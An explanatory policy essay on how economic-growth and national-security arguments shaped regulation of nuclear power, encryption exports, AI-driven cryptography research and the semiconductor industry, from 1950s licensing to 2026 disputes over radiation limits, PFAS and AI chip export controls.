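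Much of the dispute concerns very small doses of radiation. Regulators have relied on the linear no-threshold model, in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, however small. On this model, giving 100,000 people one unit of radiation each causes as many cancers as giving 1,000 people 100 units each. If doses below some threshold are harmless, money spent on reducing them is wasted. But *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that at low doses it is hard to tell whether radiation or something else caused a cancer. That makes both the model and a safe threshold difficult to prove.

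In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that existing radiation limits would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if every American received the permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. The AEC replied that the whole population could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary, and most specialists agreed that they had greatly exaggerated the risk. In 1971 the AEC nevertheless proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100, partly to reassure the public. Most plants were already releasing less than 3 per cent of the permitted amounts, so the change would have prevented little harm and would probably have cost many plants little.

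Trump argued against strict regulation in *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order he signed on 23 May 2025. He pointed out that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. It has authorized far fewer since, and only two of those have entered commercial operation.

These figures do not show that the NRC caused the decline. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis, and high interest rates made large plants more expensive. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which increased opposition to nuclear power and led to new safety requirements. The NRC has also authorized some reactors that never entered operation, and a refusal to license cannot explain those cases. Safety rules may still have discouraged companies from building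 reactors by making them more expensive.

### The changes to nuclear licensing in 2025 and 2026

Trump wrote in the order that nuclear energy could free the country from dependence on "geopolitical rivals", power artificial intelligence and create "tens of thousands of high-paying jobs". He set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The argument from economic growth is stronger now than in the 1950s because electricity demand is rising quickly, partly due to data centres.

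Trump told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months. He also told it to weigh the benefits of nuclear power for the economy and national security alongside safety. This brings back part of the dual mandate, although the NRC still does not develop reactors itself. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily.

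Trump also ordered the NRC to cut the committee of safety advisers that had questioned the Detroit reactor to the minimum the law allows. He could not abolish it by order because Anderson's reforms had written it into law. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule limiting the committee to safety-significant issues such as novel designs, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections.

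In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. Companies can now support an application with data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military has tested. They must still show that any differences in design or location are safe. Later that month the NRC adopted faster procedures for disputed licence applications and expects them to settle most cases in about a year.

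A more controversial proposal would end the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories must currently reduce doses below the legal limits wherever this is practical. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reports that the NRC would keep the limits of 100 millirem a year for the public and 5,000 for workers, and require stronger precautions as a worker's dose approached the limit. The agency would also relax a separate emissions standard from 10 millirem a year (about the dose from a chest X-ray) to 25.

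The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that this would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that the present rule already allows trade-offs with cost, and that the NRC should improve it. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, saw merit on both sides. She said that a worker wearing a respirator to avoid a small dose may suffer heat stress that does more harm. But she was concerned that the limit for workers would stay at 5,000 millirem, when an international commission recommends an average of 2,000. Actual doses have been far below the limit under the present rule.

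The NRC's independence is also in dispute. Trump's orders require it to send rule changes to the White House for approval. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, believes the orders have compromised the agency's political independence (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). Nieh denied this, saying the NRC follows the administration's general policies but makes its own regulatory decisions.

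Trump had given the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules, but Nieh said in September that the work would continue well into 2027. He also said the NRC would spend more than 18 months reviewing a reactor if it needed that long to establish that the design was safe.

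## Why did encryption export controls fall in the 1990s?

Officials gave national security and industrial growth as reasons for the same policy in the race for nuclear power, but the two conflicted in the 1990s dispute over exporting encryption. An export control, such as the current limits on selling advanced chips to China, forbids sales abroad or requires a licence for them. American officials defended the controls on encryption as necessary for national security, while software companies argued that they made American firms less competitive. Safety was also a reason to relax the controls, because weak encryption exposed ordinary computer users to thieves. By early 2000 the government had given up most of its controls on encryption, after years of pressure from companies, privacy campaigners, Congress and the courts.

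### Keys and key lengths

Encryption software scrambles a message using a secret number called a key, which is needed to unscramble it. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one. Each extra bit (binary digit) in a key doubles the number of possibilities, so a 56-bit key takes 2¹⁶ (65,536) times as long to guess as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long as a 40-bit key.

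| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all, if 40 bits takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 1 hour |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 7.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.5 × 10²² years |

People at the time could come close to an hour. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. A 128-bit key was too long for anyone to guess, and still is.

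### Encryption as a munition

The United States put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, when mostly soldiers and diplomats used it. Companies therefore needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad, as they did for weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, strongly influenced licensing decisions.

Commercial demand for encryption grew from the 1960s, when banks wanted it for wiring money, to the 1990s, when online shops wanted it for credit card numbers. In 1992 the NSA agreed with a software trade association that products with 40-bit keys could go through an export review of only one or two weeks. Products with stronger encryption still needed an individual licence.

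Export controls could be useful even if a determined spy could still find strong encryption. Most people use whatever comes with their computer, so the NSA could read more of the world's messages if popular American products had weak encryption. *Saving dollars makes sense of crypto export controls* (1995) judged the controls economically well founded but risky for the United States in the longer term.

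The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where they did not apply. Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. The strong version was so much trouble to get that most American users ended up with the weak one. Other firms made only one version. *The SAFE Bill Keying in on Encryption Reform* (1999), from CEI, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that one weak product was easier to make and distribute than two different ones. It added that some firms had left the country and incorporated where no such rules applied.

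### The Clipper chip and the 1996 compromise

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed giving users strong encryption that police could still unlock. The NSA had designed a telephone chip called Clipper, with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement known as key escrow, two government agencies would each keep half of the information needed to unlock each chip, and would hand it over to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap.

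Few people wanted to buy a telephone with encryption that the American government could unlock, and foreigners had even less reason to. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the Clipper chip's escrow feature, which gave the government access, and keep the encryption. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a study of encryption policy in May 1996. Most members of the study committee had security clearances and received classified briefings. The committee concluded that people could debate the policy sensibly without knowing the secrets, which undercut the usual reply that critics would agree with the NSA if they knew what it knew. It also found that wider use of encryption would do the country more good than harm, partly because encryption prevents crimes such as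 the theft of business secrets. It recommended keeping the controls but relaxing them gradually, starting with free export of 56-bit products.

President Clinton partly relaxed the controls in November 1996. Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products, but only if they promised to add, by the end of 1998, a way for investigators to recover the keys.

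The order also answered the companies' claim that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Clinton declared that American exports could do harm even where equivalent foreign products existed, and that courts could not review the facts about those products without exposing classified information. The companies could therefore no longer use their best evidence to challenge a decision in court.

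### Congress, *Bernstein* and the end of the controls

Members of Congress introduced several bills to loosen the rules. A majority of the House co-sponsored the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act. Five House committees reported versions of it between April and July 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000). But the defence and intelligence committees rewrote the bill to preserve the president's power to block exports. In August a Senate committee approved the PROTECT Act, which would have allowed companies to export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Its sponsor, John McCain, had backed a bill to encourage key recovery only two years earlier. Neither bill became law.

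Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein was challenging the controls in court. As a mathematics student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring permission to speak. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and a federal appeals court in California agreed, two to one, on 6 May 1999. The appeals court later withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before that happened.

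Other judges were less sympathetic. The State Department had let an engineer named Philip Karn export a book that contained encryption source code, but not a disk with the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington rejected his challenge to the refusal.

The government relaxed the controls in two main steps. The first, in 1999, let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation had shown that a small organisation could break a 56-bit key, so the concession was worth much less than it would have been in 1993.

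The larger change came in January 2000, after the White House announced it the previous September. Companies could export "retail" products with keys of any length once the government had reviewed them. People could publish source code online if they notified the government. Exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, remained restricted.

### The $60 billion forecast

Opponents of the controls often cited a forecast by the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a post to a mailing list for programmers interested in privacy, relayed a newspaper brief about the forecast. According to the brief, the controls would cost American companies up to 30 per cent of the $200 billion in computer system sales expected in 2000. Supporters of the bills in Congress also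 credited the group with a forecast of 200,000 lost jobs.

The companies that sponsored the study stood to gain from looser rules. The brief gave only the highest figure and did not explain where the 30 per cent came from. Since the forecast covered whole computer systems, it makes sense only if a great many customers would have bought their computers from foreign firms just to get better encryption.

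The figure also changed as people repeated it. Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* described it as a possible loss of $60 billion to "domestic encryption manufacturers", a much smaller industry than computer systems.

The forecast looks too high, although nobody could test it directly because it assumed the controls would stay in place and the government relaxed them before 2000. Elwell cites a 1995 study by the economist David Richardson, who estimated the exports lost to all American export controls, including those on advanced computers and machine tools. His range was $10 billion to $40 billion, with the most likely figure between $21 billion and $27 billion. The companies' figure for encryption alone exceeded that range. The comparison is rough because computer sales grew quickly in the late 1990s.

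Lost export sales also overstate the loss to the country, because the firms' workers and equipment can produce something else, though usually something less valuable. Elwell estimated the national loss from export controls at 5 to 35 per cent of the lost sales, and most likely 10 to 15 per cent. Even if the companies were right about the $60 billion, the likely cost to the country would have been $6 billion to $9 billion, or about a tenth of one per cent of the American economy. The cost could have been much larger if the controls also slowed innovation, but Elwell considered that effect far more uncertain.

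The jobs argument had a similar weakness. John Scheibel of CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned that the country would be "exporting jobs rather than encryption technology". But American technology firms were hiring rapidly in the late 1990s, so many programmers who lost a job would probably have found another quickly.

### Why did the government give way?

The wording of the new rules is good evidence that commercial pressure mattered. Officials loosened the controls for banks first, in 1997, and then for insurers, health companies and online merchants. The "retail" category in 2000 covered the mass-market products that software companies most wanted to sell. Politicians could see that online commerce was growing and that companies were angry, so the effect of this pressure did not depend on the $60 billion figure being right.

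The availability of encryption abroad strengthened the companies' case by weakening the security argument. If a hostile government could buy strong encryption in Switzerland, stopping an American firm from selling it would lose the firm a sale without helping the NSA. A Commerce Department survey had confirmed that foreign encryption was widely available, according to *Endnotes For The Computer Revolution, Encryption & True Threats to National Security*. The United States' allies had also disbanded their joint system of Cold War export controls in 1994, partly because they no longer wanted to bear its cost, as Elwell explains.

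But foreign availability does not explain the timing, because foreign products were already common in 1995, and Clinton's 1996 order acknowledged them but kept the controls. In December 1998 American negotiators persuaded 32 other countries to accept limits on mass-market encryption above 64 bits. However, each country could enforce the limits in its own way, and in 1999 the German government publicly supported strong encryption. American officials then had less hope that other countries would restrict their own firms.

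*Bernstein* probably explains why the 2000 rules let people publish source code, since Bernstein had asked for that. It explains the rest of the rules less well, because companies mainly wanted to sell finished programs and the appeals court had ruled only on source code. The government might also have won the rehearing.

Privacy campaigners helped to defeat the Clipper chip and supported the *Bernstein* lawsuit. Their influence on the export rules is hard to separate from the influence of business, because companies and civil liberties groups worked together in coalitions such as Americans for Computer Privacy. The companies had more money, and the campaigners' involvement made the cause look like more than a demand for profits.

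The security agencies seem more likely to have accepted a bargain than to have suddenly changed their minds. The Defense Department did need the commercial networks it depended on to be secure, and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre supported the new policy when the White House announced it in September 1999. But the NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, had testified against the SAFE Act earlier that year. The agencies kept their right to review products before export, and the administration asked Congress for $80 million to help the FBI deal with encrypted evidence. The agencies also risked ending up with a law that gave them less, because so many House members supported the SAFE Act.

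The controls most plausibly fell because commercial pressure and foreign competition made them too hard to defend, while Congress and the courts made it risky for the government to delay loosening them. The security argument still had some force, because officials continued to believe that strong encryption would make their work harder.

Later evidence suggests that the agencies coped. According to documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, by 2006 the agency had broken into the encrypted networks of three foreign airlines and a foreign government's nuclear department. It had also secretly worked to weaken encryption standards. The documents do not show how much more the NSA could have read if the controls had stayed. The FBI still complains that encryption hides evidence from investigators.

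### FREAK and Logjam

The controls continued to endanger people long after the government relaxed them. Browsers and websites also use a second kind of key, called a public key, to open a secure connection. An attacker breaks a public key by solving a mathematical problem, not by guessing, so it has to be much longer than an ordinary key. The export rules had limited public keys to 512 bits when the usual length was at least 1,024. Software makers added support for these weak keys so that American websites could communicate with foreign browsers, and many never removed it.

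In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK that let attackers exploit this:

1. A browser asks a website for a connection with normal encryption.
2. An attacker on the same network intercepts the request and changes it to ask for the old export version.
3. The website replies with a 512-bit key.
4. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key although it never asked for one.
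5. The attacker breaks the key and can read or alter what the user sends, including passwords.

Breaking a key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. Roughly a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's public website, still offered the weak option.

Two months later another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. About 8 per cent of the most popular encrypted websites were vulnerable. Many of these sites used the same number, so after a single week of calculation an attacker could break into individual connections in a minute or two.

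Researchers found both flaws, and it is not known whether criminals or spies had already used them. Programmers who made mistakes and website owners who left obsolete options on were also to blame. But companies would have had little reason to build 512-bit encryption into so many products if the export rules had not required it. Officials in the 1990s had treated weak encryption as bad for foreigners and good for American security, but in 2015 it also endangered Americans.

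Some opponents of the controls exaggerated the danger too. CEI predicted in July 1999 that someone would probably break 80-bit encryption before 2000. The record-setting search for a 56-bit key that year tested about 245 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 80-bit key would have taken more than 150,000 years.

### The 2026 dispute over cryptography research

The NSA has long wanted to influence research on codes as well as exports. According to *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996), the agency tried in 1975 to stop all federal grants for such research. In 2026 the agency turned to AI companies.

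Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results.

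VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies complied. But anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended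 the research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before. She accepted that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The essay disclosed that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

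Her point about borders resembles the 1990s argument about foreign availability. The security expert Christopher Soghoian made the same point more bluntly, telling Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of the agency's own worries can also count against a pause. A source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Those estimates concern the models' general ability, not how close China is to breaking encryption.

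The case for restraint is stronger in one respect than it was in the 1990s, when export controls kept strong encryption from people who needed it. The NSA is now urging organisations to adopt stronger encryption while it tries to limit research into attacks. Keeping a weakness secret can protect users until they have switched, but it can also leave them exposed for longer if a rival finds the same weakness and users see no reason to switch quickly.

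Some in the industry have accepted the government's authority this time. Sam Altman of OpenAI called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results.

The NSA is considering going further, according to Reuters' sources. It has shown the companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see significant findings first. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own research. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them.

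## How have growth and security shaped the rules for computer chips?

In the encryption dispute, officials used the security argument to defend a rule and companies used the competitiveness argument to attack it. In disputes over computer chips, the two arguments divide less clearly between supporters and opponents of rules. In the early 1990s, campaigners for safer factories won some of their demands by attaching them to a subsidy that Congress had justified by fear of Japan. In 2024, Congress exempted many subsidised chip plants from environmental review so that companies could build them sooner. The US government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia, the largest maker of those chips, argues that the restrictions weaken the United States.

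### Miscarriages among chip workers

Making a chip is largely chemistry. Workers coat a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, project a circuit pattern onto it, and use solvents and acids to remove the unwanted parts. The suits they wear in "clean rooms" are meant to protect the chips from dust. Women held about 68 per cent of the American technology industry's production jobs in the 1980s, according to Simpson's *American chipmakers had a toxic problem. Then they outsourced it* (2017).

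In 1984 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation decided to study its workers' health after employees at its chip plant in Hudson, Massachusetts, mentioned miscarriages. Harris Pastides, an epidemiologist at the University of Massachusetts, ran the study. He found 38.9 miscarriages per 100 pregnancies among women who treated wafers in furnaces and 31.3 among those who printed circuits, compared with 17.8 among women outside production, according to Bailar and LaDou (2009).

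The study covered only 34 pregnancies among production workers. About 12 ended in miscarriage, compared with about six expected at the other women's rate. A toxicologist at the Environmental Defense Fund pointed out in The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital's worker-health study* that nobody had confirmed the miscarriages medically. Pastides and his colleagues called the findings tentative.

Digital offered pregnant women jobs off the production line. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade group, sent experts to question Pastides in January 1987, at a meeting he later compared to a tribunal. The SIA then concluded that his study had "significant deficiencies", but under public pressure its members agreed to pay for a larger one. The University of California at Davis designed and ran the $3.8 million study independently, according to the university's *Miscarriages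 Tied to Making Computer Chips*. IBM hired Johns Hopkins University to examine its own plants.

*Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) describes the California team's two approaches to the question. First, the team telephoned 6,088 current and former employees of 14 companies, interviewed those who had been pregnant on the job between 1986 and 1989, and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. Second, it asked roughly 400 women to give daily urine samples, which revealed pregnancies and losses that the women might not have noticed. Laboratory staff did not know who worked where, so a worker's fears about her job could not affect the result.

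| Study | Pregnancies | Risk of miscarriage for clean-room workers, compared with other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, questionnaire | 34 in production | 1.98 times |
| California, interviews | 891 | 1.43 times |
| California, daily samples | 53 | 1.25 times |
| IBM, interviews | 1,174 | 1.40 times |
| IBM, daily samples | 92 | 1.30 times |

All four later results showed a higher risk of miscarriage, though chance alone could explain any one of them. The California interviews, for example, were compatible with anything from a 5 per cent decrease in risk to a 109 per cent increase. Differences between groups of workers inside the factories were stronger evidence than the averages. Women with the most exposure to photoresist chemicals had 2.18 times the usual risk, and ten of the 33 pregnancies in the most exposed group of all ended in miscarriage. Women who worked in clean rooms but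 were not exposed to these chemicals or to the fluorides used for etching had no extra risk.

Schenker and colleagues concluded that the solvents, mainly a family called ethylene glycol ethers, were probably a cause. They could not fully separate the effects of the ethers from those of other solvents the same women handled, and women who reported severe stress at work also miscarried more often. Simpson says the three research projects found roughly a doubling of miscarriages. That matches the results for the most heavily exposed women, but the increase among all clean-room workers was about 40 per cent in the larger studies.

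The California team measured concentrations in the air well below the legal limits, so complying with the existing rules would not have protected these women. This may be because much of the exposure was through the skin, as glycol ethers pass easily through rubber gloves.

### From denial to a voluntary phase-out

By December 1992 the industry had results from studies it had paid for, and it stopped contesting the evidence. The SIA named glycol ethers as the likely cause and said its members would phase them out faster. IBM promised to stop using them in chip production worldwide by 1995. In 1996 the National Science Foundation noted in *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* that most manufacturers had voluntarily stopped using them.

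At first, the companies mostly denied the harm rather than making arguments about jobs or Japan. They had used the same defence before, when health campaigners in California tried to ban TCE, a solvent linked to liver cancer, and Fairchild Semiconductor called a ban premature because the research was inadequate. The historian Adam Quinn recounts in Time that the campaigners still got the state to cut the legal limit drastically by the early 1980s. Better evidence of harm can refute a denial of harm but not a claim about costs, which helps explain why the miscarriage studies settled the matter so quickly once their findings agreed. Chipmakers could also replace the ethers without redesigning their products, although the substitutes cost more.

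The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed very strict exposure limits in 1993, but they never became binding. It withdrew the proposal ten years later, when American companies had largely given up the chemicals. The companies' promise to stop using them may have protected American workers as much as a rule would have. Women abroad had less protection, because American companies bought more of their memory chips from South Korea in the 1990s. IBM signed large supply contracts with Samsung and the company now called SK Hynix in 1995, the year it had set as its own deadline for giving up the chemicals.

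In 2009, South Korean scientists tested ten photoresist samples from those two companies' plants and found the most toxic of the glycol ethers in six. Samsung told Simpson that it could not reproduce the result and that its suppliers had begun changing their mixtures in the 1990s. In *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, Kim, Kim and Lim (2015) used national insurance records from 2008 to 2012 and found significantly more miscarriages among women at Korea's big electronics companies than among other women. The records did not separate production workers from office staff or show who had handled which chemicals. A later Korean study, *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, found no significant increase overall but did find one among women who packaged chips and became pregnant before 2008.

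### Sematech and the campaign for a "green" chip

While scientists were studying the miscarriages, American chipmakers were losing customers to Japanese firms. In August 1987, nine months after Digital told its employees about the Hudson results, several of the chipmakers formed a research consortium called Sematech. *Federal Research*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the decision to the market share lost to Japanese firms. Congress agreed to contribute $100 million a year for five years through the Defense Department, and the companies matched it.

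Congress's stated reason for funding Sematech, still recorded in the U.S. Code (2015), was that doing so was in the country's "national economic and security interests". Opponents thought the government should not promote particular companies. According to CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, supporters, including the Defense Department, answered that Japan's chipmakers were already getting government help. In this case, officials used the growth and security arguments to justify spending, and the spending gave others a chance to ask for conditions.

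Funding for the chip consortium Sematech was due for renewal in 1992, and the Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of the consortium with its own line in the budget. The campaign's coordinator, Rand Wilson, argued that clean factories were compatible with beating Japan, because a chip made without toxic chemicals was what would "make the US competitive".

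Sematech's replies were erratic, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip*. It ignored a request for a list of the dangerous substances it used, broke off contact after a local organiser criticised it in the press, and said it was open to dialogue on the day the campaign released its letters to two congressmen. The campaigners admitted they had little influence in Congress. But the consortium was also weak, and poorly placed to take on more opponents. One member had announced it was leaving, and Sematech's showpiece factory in Austin stood partly empty, the Los Angeles Times' *Chip-Making Partnership Suffering Growing Pains* (1991) found.

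Congress gave the campaigners the budget line they wanted. They have put the sum at $10 million, a tenth of what Sematech had been receiving from the government each year. It is hard to tell how much the money changed, because the consortium was already working on some of the same problems. It had, for example, found a way to reuse acids and replaced some arsine, a very poisonous gas, with solid arsenic. The money paid only for research, and no factory had to adopt the results. The campaigners' larger demands, such as union safety committees and a ban on inadequately tested chemicals, were not met.

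### The CHIPS Act and environmental review

Thirty years later, the fear was of depending on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. According to Time, the American share of world chip production fell from 37 per cent in 1990 to about 10 per cent in 2022. That year Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which included about $39 billion to help companies build and expand chip plants in the United States.

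The subsidy created a legal problem for the companies that received it. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, the law that the Atomic Energy Commission had tried to sidestep at Calvert Cliffs, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects they fund. A company that built a plant with its own money might never face such a review, but if it accepted a grant, the Commerce Department might have to carry one out. A full review can take years, and chipmakers and their supporters in Congress warned that the grants could delay the construction they were meant to speed up.

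Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, sponsored a bill to remove the requirement, and President Biden signed it on 2 October 2024. A subsidised plant escapes the review if it meets any one of these conditions:

- construction began by the end of 2024;
- the federal help consists only of loans or loan guarantees;
- grants cover no more than 10 per cent of the project's cost.

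The last condition can cover large grants, since an advanced plant can cost $20 billion or more. A company could receive a $2 billion grant towards such a plant without a review. The deadline for starting construction has passed, but the other two conditions have no end date.

The wording is good evidence that Congress passed the law because it was worried about delays. The deadline fell only three months after Biden signed the law, which suited companies that were already building. But the wording does little to show that the reviews would have caused serious delays. Many companies had started work before they knew whether they would be exempt, so nobody can say how many months the law saved.

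Supporters could fairly point out that the exempt plants must still obey air, water and hazardous waste laws. But critics wanted the review because it also requires officials to consider a plant's effects together and publish their findings, often before construction begins, when neighbours can still ask for changes. By 1984, Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley had 20 federal toxic clean-up sites, and chip and computer makers were responsible for 16 of them. Quinn (2024), in *Four Ways US Chipmakers Can Learn from History*, warned that the industry was often returning to states with little experience of regulating its chemicals.

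A coalition of more than 50 groups, including the United Auto Workers and the Sierra Club, wanted the Biden administration to use the subsidies to get companies to phase out hazardous chemicals, respect workers' right to form unions, and negotiate with local communities. Campaigners had used Sematech's subsidies in a similar way in 1992, but they had more leverage because Sematech needed Congress to renew its funding. By 2024, Congress had already approved the money, and both parties wanted the plants to open quickly.

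### PFAS

The other current dispute about chip factories concerns PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorinated chemicals. Researchers have linked some of them to cancer and weaker immune responses. Chipmakers use PFAS in photoresists, etching gases, and the seals and pipes for corrosive liquids, because the bond between carbon and fluorine survives heat and acid. That bond also makes the chemicals hard to destroy, so they last for a very long time in the environment once a factory releases them.

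The chip industry asks legislators to exempt it from limits on PFAS, at least for many years. It argues mainly that many uses have no substitute yet. A company would have to invent one, test it and adjust hundreds of delicate manufacturing steps, and a ban that took effect before then could stop production. The industry also argues, on security grounds, that governments should not spend billions on chip plants and then ban materials the plants cannot run without.

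Legislators have found this argument persuasive. When Maine revised its law on products containing PFAS in 2024, it exempted semiconductors and the materials used to make them. Five European governments proposed restricting nearly all PFAS across the European Economic Area in 2023, but suggested giving chip manufacturers about 13 years to adapt. The EU's chemicals agency planned to finish evaluating the proposal in 2026, leaving the decision to the European Commission and the member states. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2025 that it would prioritise reviewing new chemicals intended for data centres.

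Critics of the exemptions argue that a company with no deadline has little reason to look for a substitute. Glycol ethers offer some support for this argument, since most American chipmakers stopped using them within a few years of deciding they had to. But glycol ethers were one family of solvents with known alternatives, and PFAS have far more uses in a chip plant. A time limit that varied by use would meet much of the industry's objection while still pushing companies to look for substitutes. It would also require regulators to judge which uses are irreplaceable, and the companies hold most of the information needed to do so. The lack of a substitute also does not justify releasing the chemicals, because a factory can capture some of its waste while continuing to use them.

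### The controls on AI chips

With export controls, national security became a reason to restrict the chip industry's sales. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged the government to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips and the machines for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy partly to officials who believed that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain a lasting advantage. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed some of the research groups that shaped the policy.

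The rule required companies to get a licence to sell chips above certain performance limits. Nvidia then designed slower chips for China that fell just below those limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The 2023 revision also covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for that equipment to 21 more countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

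President Trump's administration first tightened this policy and then loosened it:

- In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped sales.
- In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue.
- In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent.
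- In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its policy on chips such as the H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions that include independent testing in the United States, checks on customers and enough supply for American buyers.

Members of Congress had tried to strengthen that last condition. The GAIN AI Act, from the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. Nvidia lobbied against it, saying it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, while Amazon and Microsoft, which buy huge numbers of its chips, supported it. Congress left the act out of the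 final bill that December.

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them, for example by buying them through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip sales, and some companies may have treated this as permission for such purchases, Quartz (2026) reported. A year later the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued guidance that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever their subsidiaries were. BIS (2026) noted that this requirement predated the abandoned rule.

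Another way around the export controls was to rent computing power from a data centre outside China, since no chip then enters the country. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a post by Introl, a company that installs data centre equipment. The Commerce Department's January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200 also requires safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie, but the policy applies only to chips exported to China and Macau.

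### Do the controls help or hurt the United States?

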